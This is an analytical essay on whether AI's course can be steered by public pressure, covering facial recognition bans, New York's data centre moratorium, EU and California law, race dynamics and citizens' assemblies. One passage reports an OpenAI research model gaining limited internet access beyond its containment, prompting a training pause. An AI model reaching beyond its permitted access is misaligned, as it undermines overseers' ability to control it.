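If a sixth developer works in a country where the rule doesn't apply, and holds back with probability 0.5, the chance that all six hold back is about 48 percent. Even perfect obedience at home couldn't raise it above 50 percent. The first country would need a treaty or some way to make the system harder for the sixth developer to build, which is the aim of chip controls.

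Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. One defection can set off the rest, and a few public commitments can make it easier for others to commit. Multiplying the probabilities also makes sense only where a single exception ruins the result. That may be true of a machine that could escape human control, but not of software that claims to read employees' emotions. If four out of five suppliers refuse to sell such software, many employees are better off whatever the fifth does. Most of AI Now's cases are like this, so "someone else will do it" is a much weaker objection to them.

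### The cost of steering

Other critics accept that governments can steer AI but think doing so would cause too much harm. On the day Kak and Myers West published their report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on how to hold AI accountable. Thierer replied in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, written for a think tank that favours free markets. He doesn't name AI Now, but he warns against something close to its main proposal. He writes that policy might treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and put them through a costly certification process that holds back products which could save lives. He prefers to rely on the many agencies and courts that can already act after something goes wrong.

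Thierer shares AI Now's doubts about audits, though he concludes that the government should encourage but not require them. The difficulty of measuring harm is also a problem for AI Now's own remedy, because a company will struggle to prove that its product doesn't cause a harm if nobody can agree on how to measure it. Bright-line rules avoid this problem, since a company only has to know what the law forbids.

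Thierer also worries about small companies. He cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the EU's planned AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront and $71,400 a year after that. These costs would be minor for a company that spends $20 million on computing for one model, but they could matter to a start-up. A badly designed burden of proof could therefore strengthen Big Tech, the opposite of what AI Now wants. Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting smaller companies.

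The larger harm is harder to see, because people whom an unreleased product would have cured never find out and so can't complain as people injured by a product can. Thierer doesn't estimate how many such people there might be, and it is hard to see how he could. Still, his objection is to AI Now's policies and not to its claim about inevitability, since a rule can only deprive us of inventions if it changes what companies build.

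Critics made much the same case in late 2026. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argues that there are better ways to deal with the risks "without shutting down innovation". Huddleston works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and discussed AI regulation with Myers West on C-SPAN that October. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that Congress has a good opportunity to pass light-touch rules because a bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

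By then, though, some AI researchers were describing much larger risks. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) begins with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building advanced AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 percent.

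Delaying AI could save more lives than it loses if it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would result in about 60 million preventable deaths. If the same delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation. AI Now can't easily use this argument, because it regards claims about extinction as unsubstantiated. It has to show that present harms such as surveillance and unfair dismissal outweigh the benefits lost through delay, which will get harder if AI produces important cures.

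### The factual disagreements

The two sides value different things, but they also disagree about several facts, and better evidence could narrow those disagreements.

- How much time does restraint buy? If the next developer is three months behind, a company that stops on its own delays the technology by about three months. A rule that covers every serious developer could buy years.
- Will the most advanced systems go on needing scarce hardware? Governments can find and inspect large data centres. They couldn't do the same for every office computer, so a steep fall in the computing power required would make most rules on development unenforceable.
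- Would China's government keep to limits that other countries could verify? The argument from the race assumes that it wouldn't. Negotiations would be better evidence than speeches in either country.
- Does a short lead turn into a permanent one? Fisher and Severini describe possible futures in which obstacles to innovation grow faster than innovation itself, keep pace with it, or fall behind. A lead of a few months is most likely to become decisive if they fall behind.
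- Can AI that assists people compete with AI that replaces them? Mechanize says it can't in the long run and Drago says it may. Companies that have tried both could supply evidence on cost and quality.
- How many useful products do strict rules prevent, and how many do they only postpone? Researchers could compare places that regulate the same product differently, though they would have to allow for companies that simply move.

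## What public pressure has and has not changed

Kak and Myers West drew their claim from recent history, so it can be checked against later events. Since 2019, public pressure has changed how some institutions use AI and where companies can build data centres. It has had much less effect on the pace of development, and almost none on who owns the technology.

### Facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland followed that summer, and Boston did the same in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further and, from January 2021, also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels.

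Apart from Portland's, these bans apply only to a city's own staff. A shop in San Francisco may still scan its customers' faces, and no city can bind federal officers. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because it had accidentally outlawed its employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognising a face. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

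Some lawmakers later loosened their restrictions on facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then in July 2022 let its police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia stopped local police from using it in 2021 and let them resume, with conditions, a year later.

Governments elsewhere were using facial recognition more. By early 2026 American immigration officers were identifying people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and in January the British government announced plans to expand its fleet of live facial recognition vans from ten to fifty. Kak and Myers West cite a 2021 *WIRED* article in a footnote, and its headline, which described the technology as being banned but still everywhere, is still accurate.

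The bans had some effect. The Post found only a handful of outside searches by San Francisco's police over about five years, whereas police in a city without a ban can run one whenever they have a photograph. So a city can greatly reduce its own use, at least for as long as the council supports the ban. This is decent evidence that the public can decide whether to allow particular uses, but it does little to show that local campaigns can stop a technology from spreading.

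### Schools and the People's AI Assembly

In September 2026, New York City restricted generative AI in schools for one year. Students through eighth grade may not use AI chatbots in school, and high schools may use generative AI only in five pilot programmes and in lessons on critical thinking. Mayor Mamdani said his team took the idea from a ban in Norway. He also said the pilots had been particularly useful to students with special needs and those learning English, and that all students could benefit from fluency in AI. He therefore probably doesn't want the ban to be permanent.

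Mamdani discussed the ban at the People's AI Assembly on 19 October 2026, which the AI Now Institute hosted with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation. Yildirim describes a queue around the block at Webster Hall that included students, worried parents and some employees of technology companies. The evening began with a video of technology executives, and the crowd booed them, especially Elon Musk. According to the summary on AI Now's press page, Mamdani argued that AI's rapid rollout is not inevitable and that public officials should hold AI companies accountable.

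He offered the city's measures as proof that officials can already do this under current law. One of them does regulate businesses, since it targets estate agents who don't disclose their use of AI in listings. The school ban is weaker proof because it restricts schools rather than AI companies. But it governs AI use in the country's largest school system, and a company that wants those students as customers now has to persuade the city.

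The city is also adopting AI itself. McDonough (2026), in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, reports that the mayor, who avoids AI personally, faces calls both to expand its use and to restrict it. A government can consistently use AI for some purposes and forbid it for others, as one would expect if AI Now's claim about inevitability is right.

Individuals have less room to choose. Devlin (2026) reports in *Down with AI doom* that 70 percent of respondents to a King's College London survey said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Devlin wants people to use their power as consumers, among other things, but the survey is evidence against relying on that power. It is hard to boycott software that an employer has installed or that came with the phone. When a school system or a city makes a rule, people don't each have to find their own way to avoid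 AI.

### Data centres in New York

Data centres are easier to stop than software, because a company can't build one without land, electricity and permits. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June.

| | Hochul's executive order | The legislature's bill |
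|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | Until the state finishes an environmental review | One year |
| Projects it leaves alone | Those with a complete application before 14 July | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
| Lasting duties | None yet, though agencies must study some | Renewable energy and labour standards from 5 megawatts |

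The order pauses certain permits from the state's environmental department. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that it doesn't affect local government permits and that it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to a year, but that is Hochul's estimate. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order contains no fixed deadline. The pause could therefore last longer than the bill's, but a later governor could also cancel the order.

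The bill's more important effects would come after its pause. According to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026), data centres of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two thirds starting in 2035 and 90 percent starting in 2040. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Hochul had until December to approve the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that she had not done so by 2 December, when the bill's supporters held a rally.

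Even the weaker measure affects a lot of construction. In May 2026, requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts, about 240 times the order's threshold for a single site. More than 8 gigawatts of that had been added to the queue in 2025. Some of these projects would not have been built anyway, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

Data centre developers can also build in another state. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed moratoria by June 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed it with an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' demand for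 electricity rose 17 percent worldwide in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity demand as a whole. Those figures predate New York's order, but a pause in one state is unlikely to make much difference to the worldwide total.

Campaigners can apparently win a moratorium without first winning the argument about whether AI is progress. Kak and Myers West had written that the public could gain control "only once" people stopped equating AI with progress. But Hochul still called it progress when she explained her moratorium on data centres. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, and she also mentioned water and noise. AI Now could reply that she wants better terms for data centres, which is much less than control over AI's trajectory.

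### The midterm elections

AI did not seem to decide votes in the November 2026 midterms outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). The AI Now Institute lists a discussion of the midterms, in which its data centre policy fellow took part, under the title "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy", which is too strong for most of the country.

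Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. If both candidates in a race promise to do something about data centres, the result is weak evidence of what voters want done. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. This is somewhat better evidence of public feeling, although such groups often support candidates who were likely to win anyway.

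Reuters listed investors' fear that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction among the reasons for the sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November. According to Transformer, strong federal legislation has become much more likely. Any such bill will still need the signature of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president. So far the election has changed who will write the bills, and the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027.

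### The pace of development

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI kept its place among the leading developers even though its competitors carried on during the pause, which is good evidence against the view that a leading company can never stop without falling behind.

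OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence of public control. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and no public body could have made it continue the pause. Public concern may have made the decision easier. Eight days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown. But OpenAI said it stopped because of a fault in its own containment, and a careful company would do that even without outside complaints.

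METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a less encouraging finding on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

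The two findings concern different companies, but a rough calculation shows how little a short pause matters at that speed. If OpenAI were also improving its models at twice the earlier rate, a year without pauses would bring two years' progress by the old standard. Stopping for eleven days, and losing all the progress it would have made in that time, would reduce this to about 1.94 years. OpenAI would have to stop for six months to bring the annual total back to the old rate.

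Companies could slow down for longer if they slowed down together, but competition law may forbid such an agreement, and some in the industry have asked for an exemption. Lina Khan, whom Mamdani has chosen to lead New York City's Economic Development Board, told the People's AI Assembly that companies don't need an exemption to stop their products from hacking governments. She is right, since each company can secure its own products. But her answer doesn't address pace, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Opponents of concentrated power have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors, but if they also want AI to slow down, they need the government to order it.

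### Law and ownership

Europe has passed the most ambitious law on AI but recently delayed part of it. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are close to the burden of proof that AI Now wants, because a company must assess and document its system before selling it. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

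The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make naked images of real people, from 2 December 2026. Since February 2025, the Act has also forbidden employers to use AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The workplace ban is almost exactly the bright-line rule that Kak and Myers West asked for in 2023.

The bans on specific uses are in force, but the broader burden of proof on companies has been delayed. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. A ban on reading employees' emotions needs far fewer standards. It also costs the industry much less, because few companies depend on selling such software, while the duties for high-risk systems affect a large market and attract much more lobbying.

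California partly reversed the defeat of SB 1047 by passing a narrower law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

AI Now can point to little change in ownership. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which had looked possible when AI Now published *Artificial Power*. He instead ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, and cited competition from AI chatbots as a reason not to go further. Two months later another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell WhatsApp and Instagram. These rulings show that a government can fail to change who owns the technology even after years of trying, but like the mergers that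 regulators allowed, they don't prove that the outcome was inevitable.

Daly cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which credits industry with over nine in ten of the notable models of 2025. The figure shows that universities and governments build very few of these models, and the campaigns of 2026 were unlikely to change that. It is less informative about Big Tech, because "industry" includes start-ups and Chinese companies as well as Google and Microsoft. The share would stay above 90 percent even if a hundred small companies replaced the largest ones.

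### Whether AI has to fail

Brennan and colleagues also stated in *Artificial Power* that AI had no profitable uses in sight and that its flaws were intractable. The first statement is now wrong about the companies that use AI. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work using AI, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would have cost far more.

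Average gains are smaller. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. It is also less clear whether the companies that sell AI will earn back what they have spent. Reuters listed doubts about returns on AI spending among the causes of November's fall in shares. A product can save its customers a lot of money while its maker loses money on every sale, so Brennan and colleagues may still be right about the developers' finances.

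"Intractable" was also too strong for at least one well-known flaw, making up answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In late 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting but 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently reduce the problem a great deal, though one of the strongest models still has a high rate. Keeping capable models contained looks harder, as OpenAI's pause suggests.

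AI Now's claim about inevitability doesn't depend on either statement. A city can ban facial recognition that works perfectly, and may have more reason to, since accurate software is better for surveillance. Hochul's worries about water and electricity bills would be the same however good the models were. But AI is harder to resist in practice when it works, because a town then has to decide whether refusing it is worth losing the benefits. Campaigners who tell people that AI doesn't work will also lose credibility with anyone who finds it useful every day.

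### A citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that a citizens' assembly could slow AI but slogans won't. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and argue that the second gives companies an excuse to continue the first. They compare both races to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They think neither race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

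To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose two rivals each gain 4 if both hold back, a side that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and a side that holds back while the other races gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a side that is more than 75 percent sure the other will do the same. At 80 percent, for example, holding back is worth 3.2 on average, compared with 3 for racing. But if racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5, because the lead becomes permanent, racing is better however much the two sides trust each other. Landemore's proposal therefore depends on whether a short lead would last, which is one of the disputed facts in the argument about China.

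If the race is a stag hunt, the rivals mainly need assurance, which Landemore divides into verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Landemore objects that evaluators can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, when the companies engage them and set the limits they judge by. METR's work at Anthropic supports the objection. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave a rival with little to check.

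The witness would be an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The audience at the People's AI Assembly, by contrast, had chosen to come and mostly agreed with the speakers. People in Beijing or at OpenAI would have little reason to accept that audience's judgement, but they might accept the judgement of a representative group that had heard evidence from all sides.

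National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and voters agreed. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months writing proposals for climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. Nine months is a long time if AI progress has doubled in speed. The Irish and French assemblies each had a government that could act on their advice. A world assembly would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments separately, and each would still want to know what the other was going to do.
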